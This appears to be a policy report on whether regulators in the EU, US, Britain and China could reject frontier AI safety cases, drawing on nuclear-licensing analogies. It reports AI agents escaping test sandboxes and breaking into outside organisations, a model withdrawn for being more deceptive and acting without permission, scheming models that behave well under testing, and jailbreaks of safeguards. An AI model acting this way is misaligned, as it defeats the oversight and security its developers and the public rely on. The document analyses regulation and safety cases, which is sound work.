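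Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can "request" that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider that ignores a request. The Commission can request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can request a withdrawal wherever this is "necessary and appropriate", which is a vaguer test for a more drastic measure. A company fighting a withdrawal in court would probably argue that it was disproportionate.

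*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure therefore applies to any company with sales above €500 million. It equals about eleven days of worldwide sales, or about 55 days of EU sales for a developer that makes a fifth of its sales there. A company told to withdraw its main model for longer than that might lose less revenue by paying the fine and keeping the model on the market. Open defiance would have other consequences, though, and the Commission could presumably bring a second case.

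The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a "prima facie" finding that the provider has broken the law, meaning one that looks sound before a full investigation. The measures can include keeping a model off the market, which is the nearest European equivalent to refusing a model before release.

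The Commission's power to order interim measures under the regulation may not survive a legal challenge. The Commission adopted the regulation under two articles of the AI Act that let it set the procedure for evaluations and fines, and none of the regulation's six introductory recitals mentions interim measures. A developer could argue that procedural rules can't create a power to keep a product off the market. The Commission could answer that the Act already lets it request a restriction, and that an interim order only brings the restriction forward. No court has had to decide, because the Commission hasn't issued an interim order.

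### Why this is not a duty to approve

In Europe, developers submit something close to a safety case. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets this requirement. A company can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the code or in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI write a general safety framework, then a Safety and Security Model Report for each model explaining how they identified, analysed and reduced systemic risks. They must give the AI Office this report before they place the model on the market, according to *The EU’s General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that they must repeat the risk assessment behind the report before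 a significant update.

In the model report, a developer must explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, what safety margin it has left, and what conditions would invalidate that explanation. These correspond fairly closely to the argument and scope of a safety case. But the developer sets its own acceptance criteria and decides that the model meets them.

The AI Office receives the developer's model report, but the developer doesn't need the Office to accept it before releasing the model. There is no waiting period like the 21 days for British offshore wells, so a developer could send the report and release the model on the same day. To stop the release, the AI Office would have to build a case against the model and defend it in court.

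A late objection is also less effective if the company has published the model's weights, because anyone may have copied them and a recall can't retrieve the copies. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for European customers within hours.

### How the EU has used its powers

The first test of regulators' powers came from accidents rather than a model report. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests.

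Both companies gave the Commission documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed in October that the office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, but did not name the companies (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

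The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests each and had their replies by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined either company or restricted any of their models.

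The case may depend on an exemption in the AI Act, which doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The break-ins happened during tests, and lawyers cited by Constantin think the exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority. But Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the development of their models, as well as from their sale and use. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment. The wording of Article 55 supports them, though it is less clear how the duty applies to a model the company hasn't released and may never release.

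The Commission had held its powers for only four months, so it is too early to call it timid. The American nuclear regulator took almost 22 months to reject Oklo's application. But Oklo couldn't build its reactor during the review, while OpenAI and Anthropic have kept selling their models in Europe.

Italy's data protection authority has stopped a major AI product much faster, on privacy grounds. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks and made changes before restoring it. In January 2025 the authority ordered a block on the chatbot of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In both cases it could say the company had failed to meet a specific duty under privacy law, so it didn't have to judge whether the model was dangerous.

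### The American order and its unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directs the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, to decide which models are "covered frontier models" based on a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can also choose those partners together with the government. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or any other requirement for permission.

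The order would be a weak form of review even if every developer took part. It provides for at most 30 days of access, so a developer could offer only two. The test concerns cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not be covered if its hacking ability was mediocre. The developer hands over a model for testing without arguing that it is safe, and no official is responsible for accepting or rejecting anything.

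The administration finished the details of its framework for voluntary AI safety tests in early August. A White House official confirmed this to Reuters but didn't explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders couldn't tell from the order, including which models the framework covered. The administration doesn't seem to have published it by early December.

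Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, because developers who knew the test questions could train a model to do badly on them. But Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out that officials could keep the tests classified and still publish a general threshold of computing power or capability. Developers would then know whether the government was reviewing them.

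### Whether the framework is really voluntary

Critics with different politics think the United States now has a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made this argument from the right in June, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner also wrote, makes it from the left.

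Their evidence comes mostly from the five weeks after the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 openly, but at the government's request it launched the model only to a small group of partners, which Sam Altman called "bad news". The government had vetted the partners, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by a risk consultancy. OpenAI said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch.

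OpenAI therefore waited twelve days for permission that no law required. The government approved a smaller release than OpenAI had planned, which is a partial refusal in the sense used earlier for offshore platforms. It is hard to call OpenAI's consent voluntary when the government had just taken a competitor's models off the market.

The process still falls short of licensing, because an applicant for a licence knows what to submit, what standard to meet and how to appeal. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI had none of this. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the administration's approach in June as a series of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It worries more about a president who can secretly clear one company's model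 and hold back its rival's.

The arrangement would also be vulnerable to a legal challenge from a developer. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration couldn't lawfully create a permit system without statutory authority, and that the courts would quickly stop an attempt. Nobody has tested this for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI complied. A company that sells to the government and wants its goodwill has little reason to sue over a twelve-day delay, but it might have a very good reason to sue over a delay of a year. The government's success in June is therefore weak evidence that it could sustain a longer delay.

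### The White House accord

In September 2026 several leading companies signed an accord with the White House, also voluntary, on how they would control their own models. On 3 December officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set deadlines, which the Singaporean broadcaster CNA lists from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and announce a process for checking that its models don't enter computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

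These steps could improve safety, particularly if auditors see problems that managers would rather ignore. But the company hires the auditor, and the committee is part of the company's board. The accord's milestones don't require a company to convince any outsider before a release, whereas the owner of the Byron nuclear plant had to convince a panel of judges.

The government's technical advice also leaves the decision to the developer. On 16 October three agencies published ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions. One contributor was CAISSI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, which was called CAISI until the autumn. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise developers to assess the risks before starting a training run, an evaluation or a deployment, and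 to start or resume only when the company's leadership is satisfied. This resembles the reasoning of a safety case, except that the company both makes the argument and decides whether to accept it.

### What the states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but no state official can use the law to hold back a release. A company with a weak framework can largely comply by publishing and following it.

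New York nearly went further. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned a developer from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that replaced the ban with duties modelled on California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

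Under New York's original ban on dangerous releases, developers would not have needed the state's approval to release a model. They would have judged the risk themselves, and the attorney general could have sued after the release. Still, a developer would have had to consider how its reasoning would look in court after a disaster. Under the amended law, it mainly has to worry about whether it disclosed enough and told the truth.

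Under the 2025 version of another Californian bill, SB 813, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have gained some protection against lawsuits. A developer that was refused certification would not have had this protection but could still have released its model, so the effect of a refusal would have depended on how much the developer feared being sued. The private bodies would also have had a reason to be lenient if developers could choose between them.

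Illinois has also taken up frontier AI in SB 315. Congress may override at least some of these state laws. In June 2026, the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft that would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws.

### Why Britain can test but not refuse

Britain's AISI is one of the most experienced government testing bodies, but Britain has no power to act on what it finds. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported in September 2026, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, that British regulators can't require tests of an AI system before release or block the release of one they consider too dangerous. Developers deal with AISI voluntarily.

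Existing British laws mostly apply once an AI system is in use, and they place duties on the user more than the developer. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can ask a court to block an online service that seriously breaks the country's online safety rules. It could use this power to have a chatbot blocked in Britain over illegal content, but not to demand evidence that a new model is safe before launch. The committee wants a single regulator and prior approval for some high-risk systems. The government has not yet passed a bill to create either.

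### What China's registration tests

China is the only one of the four that requires official clearance before launch. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register if it offers the mainland public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also controls online content. Registration is formally called "filing", but in practice a company waits for the authorities to accept its papers before launching.

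A Chinese technical standard published in 2024 explains what regulators look for. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system, and the others include discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. The developer prepares at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

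These thresholds give Chinese officials an explicit numerical acceptance criterion, which reviewers of frontier AI safety cases lack. Officials could set one because it is fairly easy to check whether a chatbot gives a forbidden answer. It is much harder to test whether a model could escape its developer's control or cause a catastrophe once a decade. A model could easily pass the Chinese tests and still be very good at hacking. Registration also applies only to services for the public, so a company can train a model and use it internally without registering.

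Some evidence suggests that the Chinese authorities send applications back. In 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company asked its peers what to change and passed on the second attempt, and the process took months. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. It publishes the services it registers but not those it turns away, so there is no refusal rate to compare with the Australian offshore regulator's.

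The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that China has turned registration into licensing and that the state can now veto AI products and their output. The institute is warning Washington against pre-release vetting, and its argument applies most strongly to reviews of content. The argument is a reason to write down the grounds for refusal in advance, though it doesn't show that a review limited to catastrophic risk would become censorship.

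### How the regimes compare

Signatories to the European code submit something close to a safety case, but they can release a model without waiting for the regulator to approve it. Chinese companies must wait for approval, which depends mainly on the content their models produce.

| Jurisdiction | What the developer submits | Must anyone accept it before release? | Who can order a halt? | Use of the power so far |
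|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | A model report, if it signed the code | No | The Commission | Requests for information only |
| United States (federal) | Access to the model, if it chooses | Not by law | The Commerce Department, through export controls | Against Anthropic in June 2026 |
| California | A public framework, model reports and incident reports | No | Nobody under SB 53 | No such power |
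| New York (from January 2027) | Disclosures similar to California's | No | Nobody under the amended RAISE Act | No such power |
| Britain | Nothing, though some give AISI access | No | Nobody, before release | No such power |
| China | A security assessment and registration papers | Yes, for many public services | The Cyberspace Administration | At least one reported send-back, no published refusals |

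## On what grounds could a regulator reject a frontier AI safety case?

A regulator that rejects a safety case has to say which standard the case failed. British nuclear inspectors can point to published numerical targets and a legal duty to reduce risk. Frontier AI has only the thresholds that each developer sets for itself. A regulator that demanded high assurance against catastrophe would probably have to reject every case involving the most dangerous capabilities, while one that asked only for what developers can already show would reject very few.

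A regulator could still send a case back for missing information or accept it for limited use only. These decisions are easier to defend, but they don't settle how much risk is acceptable for a general release.

### How British nuclear inspectors get a standard

ONR publishes numerical targets in its Safety Assessment Principles, the guidance its inspectors use to judge a safety case. Each target has two values. ONR expects every new plant to meet at least the "basic safety level". Once a plant also meets the much stricter "basic safety objective", inspectors normally stop pressing for improvements.

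| What the target limits | Basic safety level | Basic safety objective |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation dose to a member of the public in normal operation | 1 millisievert a year | 0.02 millisieverts a year |
| One person's risk of death from accidents at the site | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| Chance of an accident that kills 100 people or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |

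The dose limit of 1 millisievert is law, and the accident targets are ONR's own policy. ONR has a clear ground to refuse a design that misses a basic safety level. A design between the two values isn't automatically acceptable, because British law requires companies to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable, a duty known as ALARP. A company must take a safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. ONR can therefore object to a case that meets every basic safety level if the company has left out a measure that this duty requires.

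Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 100 people. That is an average of 0.001 deaths a year, or 0.06 over 60 years. At an assumed £2 million per death avoided, removing the risk is worth £120,000. British regulators have suggested that a company should spend up to about ten times the benefit where the risk to the public is high, which would raise the limit to £1.2 million. The company would have to make a £1 million modification that removed the risk, but could decline a £10 million one. A real calculation would also count evacuations and contaminated land.

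Nobody can count accidents this rare, so engineers calculate their probability from the failure rates of parts that fail more often. If a pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, two independent pumps would both fail once in a million. But pumps of the same design may share a flaw, so ONR generally doesn't accept claims of fewer than one failure in 100,000 attempts for such a system. An inspector doesn't have to prove that the pumps are faulty to reject a calculation that relies on a lower failure rate.

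### Thresholds that developers write

Frontier AI has no equivalent of these figures. Buhl and colleagues use "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, which leaves open how much risk is acceptable. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people in one incident, but sets no maximum probability. The EU's AI Act doesn't set one either.

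Developers set their own standards for acceptable risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) classifies a model's capability as "High" if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could introduce unprecedented new ones. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys a High model and while it develops a Critical one, but OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient. Companies also still do much of the testing internally, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

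The new laws have not replaced these frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework as its basis for managing the most serious risks.

Feakins and colleagues compare AI developers' thresholds with the safety integrity levels that engineers in other industries use to decide how much a system must reduce a risk. Carmakers can take these levels from an international standard, whereas AI developers set their own thresholds. Engineers in other industries also derive a system's specific requirements from regulations and industry standards. Feakins and colleagues consider the lack of these one of the most significant obstacles to safety cases for advanced AI.

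If a regulator enforced each developer's own framework, developers could also rewrite the standard they had to meet, including its thresholds. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). An update was reasonable because the technology had changed a great deal since then.

OpenAI has since proposed shared standards, described in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to cross a set capability limit. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. A regulator could use this measure to decide when to demand a safety case, but not whether to accept it. OpenAI's chief scientist,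 Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories, and the proposal left open who would enforce the limits.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's newsletter post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A regulator could cite the body's standards, although the applicants would have helped write them.

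### What OpenAI thinks a safety case should cover

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026. The guidelines concern reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good results. OpenAI thinks developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any such training run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

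The documents would cover alignment (whether the model acts as its developer intends), containment and monitoring. For alignment, the developer would fix training tasks that reward cheating and track whether the model recognises that it is being tested. For containment, it would attack its own sandboxes, the isolated environments where models run, to find gaps. It would also keep tamper-proof records of its agents' actions, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. For monitoring, a run would pause automatically if nobody responded to a priority alert in time.

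卜 describes a fairly demanding internal review in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone from another team would look for holes in the argument and write a dissent report, and the training team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. Auditors would have enough access to check the argument. If a new problem invalidated the argument, the company would start a plan to pause every affected run.

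These guidelines partly address the complaint from Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases start too late, because OpenAI would build the argument during training. OpenAI's dissent report could also help prevent "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

OpenAI's guidelines don't cover the use of a model inside the company or its release to customers. They list what a developer should document but don't set a maximum level of risk. A regulator could therefore use them to reject a safety case that lacks an argument about containment, but would struggle to reject one because its containment was too weak.

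### Why a regulator might have to reject everything or almost nothing

The lack of an agreed standard creates a dilemma for any regulator with the power to refuse:

1. A consistent regulator applies the same standard to every developer.
2. The standard demands either high assurance against catastrophe or only what leading developers can currently show.
3. No developer can currently provide high assurance for the most dangerous capabilities.
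4. A regulator that demands high assurance therefore rejects every case involving those capabilities.
5. Leading developers can produce similar evidence, so a regulator that asks only for what they can show rejects almost none.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has argued in detail that companies are unlikely to provide high assurance. He suggests requiring a company to show that it will create less than a 0.25% chance of existential catastrophe over its lifetime. He gives companies less than a 20% chance of managing this if, within four years, they build AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all work that can be done remotely.

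Weak security is one obstacle to a high-assurance safety case. Anyone who stole a model's weights could remove its safeguards, so Greenblatt thinks such a case would very likely require a company to protect the weights against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. He doesn't expect any company to achieve this in four years.

The other obstacle is scheming, in which a model hides its real goals while it waits for a chance to pursue them. A scheming model would try to behave well in tests, so good results are weak evidence against scheming. Greenblatt could imagine very favourable evidence lowering his estimate of the probability of scheming to about 3%. Other safeguards would then have to reduce the risk twelvefold to reach 0.25%. He thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that the company couldn't achieve even a tenfold reduction and remain competitive.

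Greenblatt's numbers are personal estimates, and someone who thought scheming very unlikely from the start would estimate a lower risk. The regulator would need a way to settle that disagreement before it could accept the case.

Actual safety cases also fall far short of Greenblatt's standard. Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) recommends that a case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* describes a more modest exercise on a model already in use. The team identified nine pathways to harm and argued in a couple of pages on each that the risk was low. If "low" meant a 0.1% chance for each pathway, the total would be about 0.9%, more than three times his limit.

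OpenAI's statements support the claim that developers can't yet provide high assurance. In September 2026 it said the industry hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. The claim is weaker for some kinds of misuse, because a developer can pay people to attack a model's safeguards for thousands of hours and count how often they succeed. A regulator might therefore reasonably demand strong evidence that the model won't help a novice make a biological weapon.

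Greenblatt doubts companies would stop if they couldn't make a high-assurance case, because the pause might have to last many years, which would destroy a company's position at the frontier. He also thinks a company notably more responsible than its rivals should often keep going, since it could use its more powerful models to reduce the danger from other companies' AI, even if it couldn't prove its own models safe. He expects company leaders to agree, as they are likely to trust their own companies even more than he does.

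This argument is stronger against a developer pausing unilaterally than against one obeying a regulator. Every developer can believe it is the responsible one, and a common standard would at least prevent a less careful domestic rival from taking the lead. Greenblatt excludes pauses imposed on all the major developers from his argument.

The events of 2026 fit Greenblatt's expectation that companies will accept only short delays. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Its largest planned run was still on hold when it announced the pause in August. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, InfoCom reports. Both delays are much shorter than the pause Greenblatt thinks high assurance would require.

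The weakest step in the dilemma is the claim that an achievable standard would reject almost nothing. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so the standard that the newer model failed was achievable. Sam Altman described the decision as normal and said the model wouldn't have been good for users. But it may be easier for a company to drop a disappointing product than for a regulator to stop one the company wants to sell.

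### One submission and four possible verdicts

A regulator could also refuse a case without first deciding how much risk is acceptable. An invented submission shows what would happen. A developer wants to release an AI agent to the public with access to the internet. The agent can break into well-defended computer systems, and the developer claims that it will almost never do so without permission. The safety case includes these facts:

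- The agent made no unauthorised break-ins during 30,000 realistic test tasks.
- The developer's previous agent, which is on sale and has similar hacking skills, made six on the same tasks.
- An automated monitor caught 99% of the break-ins that staff staged to test it.
- The tests used a version of the agent from two weeks before training ended.

The agent attempted no break-ins in 30,000 test tasks, but that would happen about 5% of the time even if its true rate were 1 in 10,000. The tests therefore can't rule out a rate of up to 1 in 10,000 with the usual 95% confidence. The developer expects customers to give the agent ten million tasks a day. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, it would attempt 1,000 break-ins a day, and the monitor would miss about ten.

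**Missing information.** The American nuclear regulator denied Oklo's application because it lacked information, without ruling on the reactor's safety. An AI regulator could likewise send this case back, since the developer hasn't tested the version it wants to release. A careful rival would have tested that version and would pass. But this developer might repeat its tests on the release version in a few weeks and get the same results, and the regulator would then need another reason to refuse. If the regulator kept inventing new questions, the developer could fairly complain that it was using them to hide a refusal it couldn't justify.

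A regulator could reject a safety case because nobody can rule out a particular hazard. Japan's nuclear regulator rejected Tsuruga 2 because it couldn't rule out an active fault under the reactor. An AI regulator would refuse the agent on the same ground. To show that the monitor would miss no more than one break-in a year, the developer would need about 110 million clean test tasks. Even those might not be enough if the agent could recognise tests and behave better during them.

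A rival with an equally skilled agent would fail too. The Japanese rule could distinguish between reactors because other owners satisfied the regulator about their sites. A similar rule for frontier AI would again mean rejecting everything, unless the regulator limited it to hazards that a good test can exclude. OpenAI has responded to doubt more mildly. In August 2026, it explained that it had applied its strictest security safeguards to work on its Astra models because it had determined that they "may have" critical cyber capability. Some of the work stayed paused until it met the new requirements, but OpenAI didn't abandon the models.

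**Added risk.** A regulator could ask only whether the agent is more dangerous than models already on the market. OpenAI's framework includes a related requirement that a risk be "net new", among other criteria, before the company prioritizes the capability. Under a test of added risk, the regulator would accept the agent because it is probably an improvement. If the old and new agents were equally likely to break in, the chance that the old one would commit all six break-ins is only 1 in 64.

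The comparison is only as good as the older product, and a regulator may never have accepted that product. Small increases in risk can also add up. If a regulator let each model be 20% riskier than the last, the tenth new model would be about six times as risky as the original. A fixed baseline would prevent this, but companies and officials can still disagree about how much risk a flaw adds, as they did over how serious a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was. Still, the test would probably have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, which did worse than its predecessor.

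**Limited use.** OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and again before release to customers. A regulator could also approve use in stages. It might refuse general release but allow vetted organisations to run 10,000 tasks a day for six months, in sandboxes with no live internet access. At the highest rate consistent with the test results, the agent would attempt one break-in a day, and the monitor would miss one every 100 days. The agent would also have to escape its sandbox to reach an outside system. The regulator would need good evidence that the sandbox is secure, since OpenAI's agents escaped from one in July 2026.

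Six months of limited use would add about 1.8 million tasks to the evidence. If staff found no attempted break-ins among them, they could lower the maximum plausible rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 600,000. On general release, that rate would still allow about one undetected break-in every six days.

| Ground | Verdict on the invented case | Would a similar rival get the same verdict? |
|---|---|---|
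| Missing information | Send back | Only if it had also failed to test its final version |
| Hazard not ruled out | Refuse | Yes |
| Added risk | Accept | Only if its agent were no riskier than those on sale |
| Limited use | Accept for vetted users and refuse general release | Yes, if its evidence and safeguards were as good |

### What the duty to reduce risk could add

Under the British duty, a regulator could refuse a safety case without relying on an exact risk level. Suppose a competitor's monitor caught 99.9% of staged break-ins and cost only slightly more to run. The regulator could refuse the invented case until the developer adopted a similar monitor or explained why it couldn't. The standard would rise whenever one company found a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, and a developer that had fallen behind would fail it. Companies might respond by keeping their improvements secret,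 so the regulator would need to see what safeguards all of them were using.

The usual comparison of costs and benefits works badly for the largest catastrophes. Feakins and colleagues point out that an existential catastrophe seems infinitely severe even when its probability is negligible, and they suggest ALARP to avoid this problem. But the level of spending that can be justified still depends heavily on the probability. If a model had a one in a million chance per year of killing all eight billion people, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year. At £2 million per death, removing that risk would be worth £16 billion a year. If the chance were one in a billion, the figure would be £16 million. Since nobody can currently tell these probabilities apart, a developer and a regulator could each justify almost any level of spending.

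The duty would therefore work best for comparing safeguards that companies already know how to build. It wouldn't help a regulator decide what to do when every developer had adopted the best available monitor and the remaining risk was still too high. ONR's basic safety levels deal with that situation for nuclear plants, because a company can't rely on cost alone to justify a new design that doesn't meet them. An AI regulator would need a similar limit, and would have to be willing to apply it to every developer at once.

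## What did the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 show?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, by imposing export controls on them three days after their release. It lifted the controls 18 days later. The suspension shows that the government has a power it can use against a frontier developer and is willing to use it. It is much weaker evidence that the government could reject a safety case, because Anthropic hadn't submitted one, officials had published no standard, and the order's legal basis was doubtful. The administration's motives are also hard to judge, because it was already in a dispute with Anthropic over the military use of its models.

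### The dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use a wartime production law to compel it to supply its models without restrictions.

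Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing business with it. This history comes from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's ruling in a case Anthropic brought.

The dispute was still in court when the Commerce Department acted in June. A judge in California had blocked one of the Pentagon's orders in March, according to CGTN (2026), but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the supply-chain designation while a separate case proceeded. The appeals judges thought the financial harm to one company was "relatively contained" and were reluctant to manage how the military obtained AI during a war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain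 Risk*.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in the Californian case that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government's only justification was a four-page memo written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Government lawyers had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that the government was expected to fight the ruling.

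### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model that is extremely good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the American government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before the launch without finding a "universal" jailbreak, a way round the safeguards that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

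It isn't clear whether the government approved the release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified the government several times and officials hadn't objected. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to the company who said the government had approved it. If officials merely stayed silent, Anthropic was in roughly the position of a British well operator whose notice had drawn no objection, except that no law defined what the silence meant.

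On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, called the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to warn that users could jailbreak the models. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. A letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone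 that night.

### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon's researchers had used prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused.

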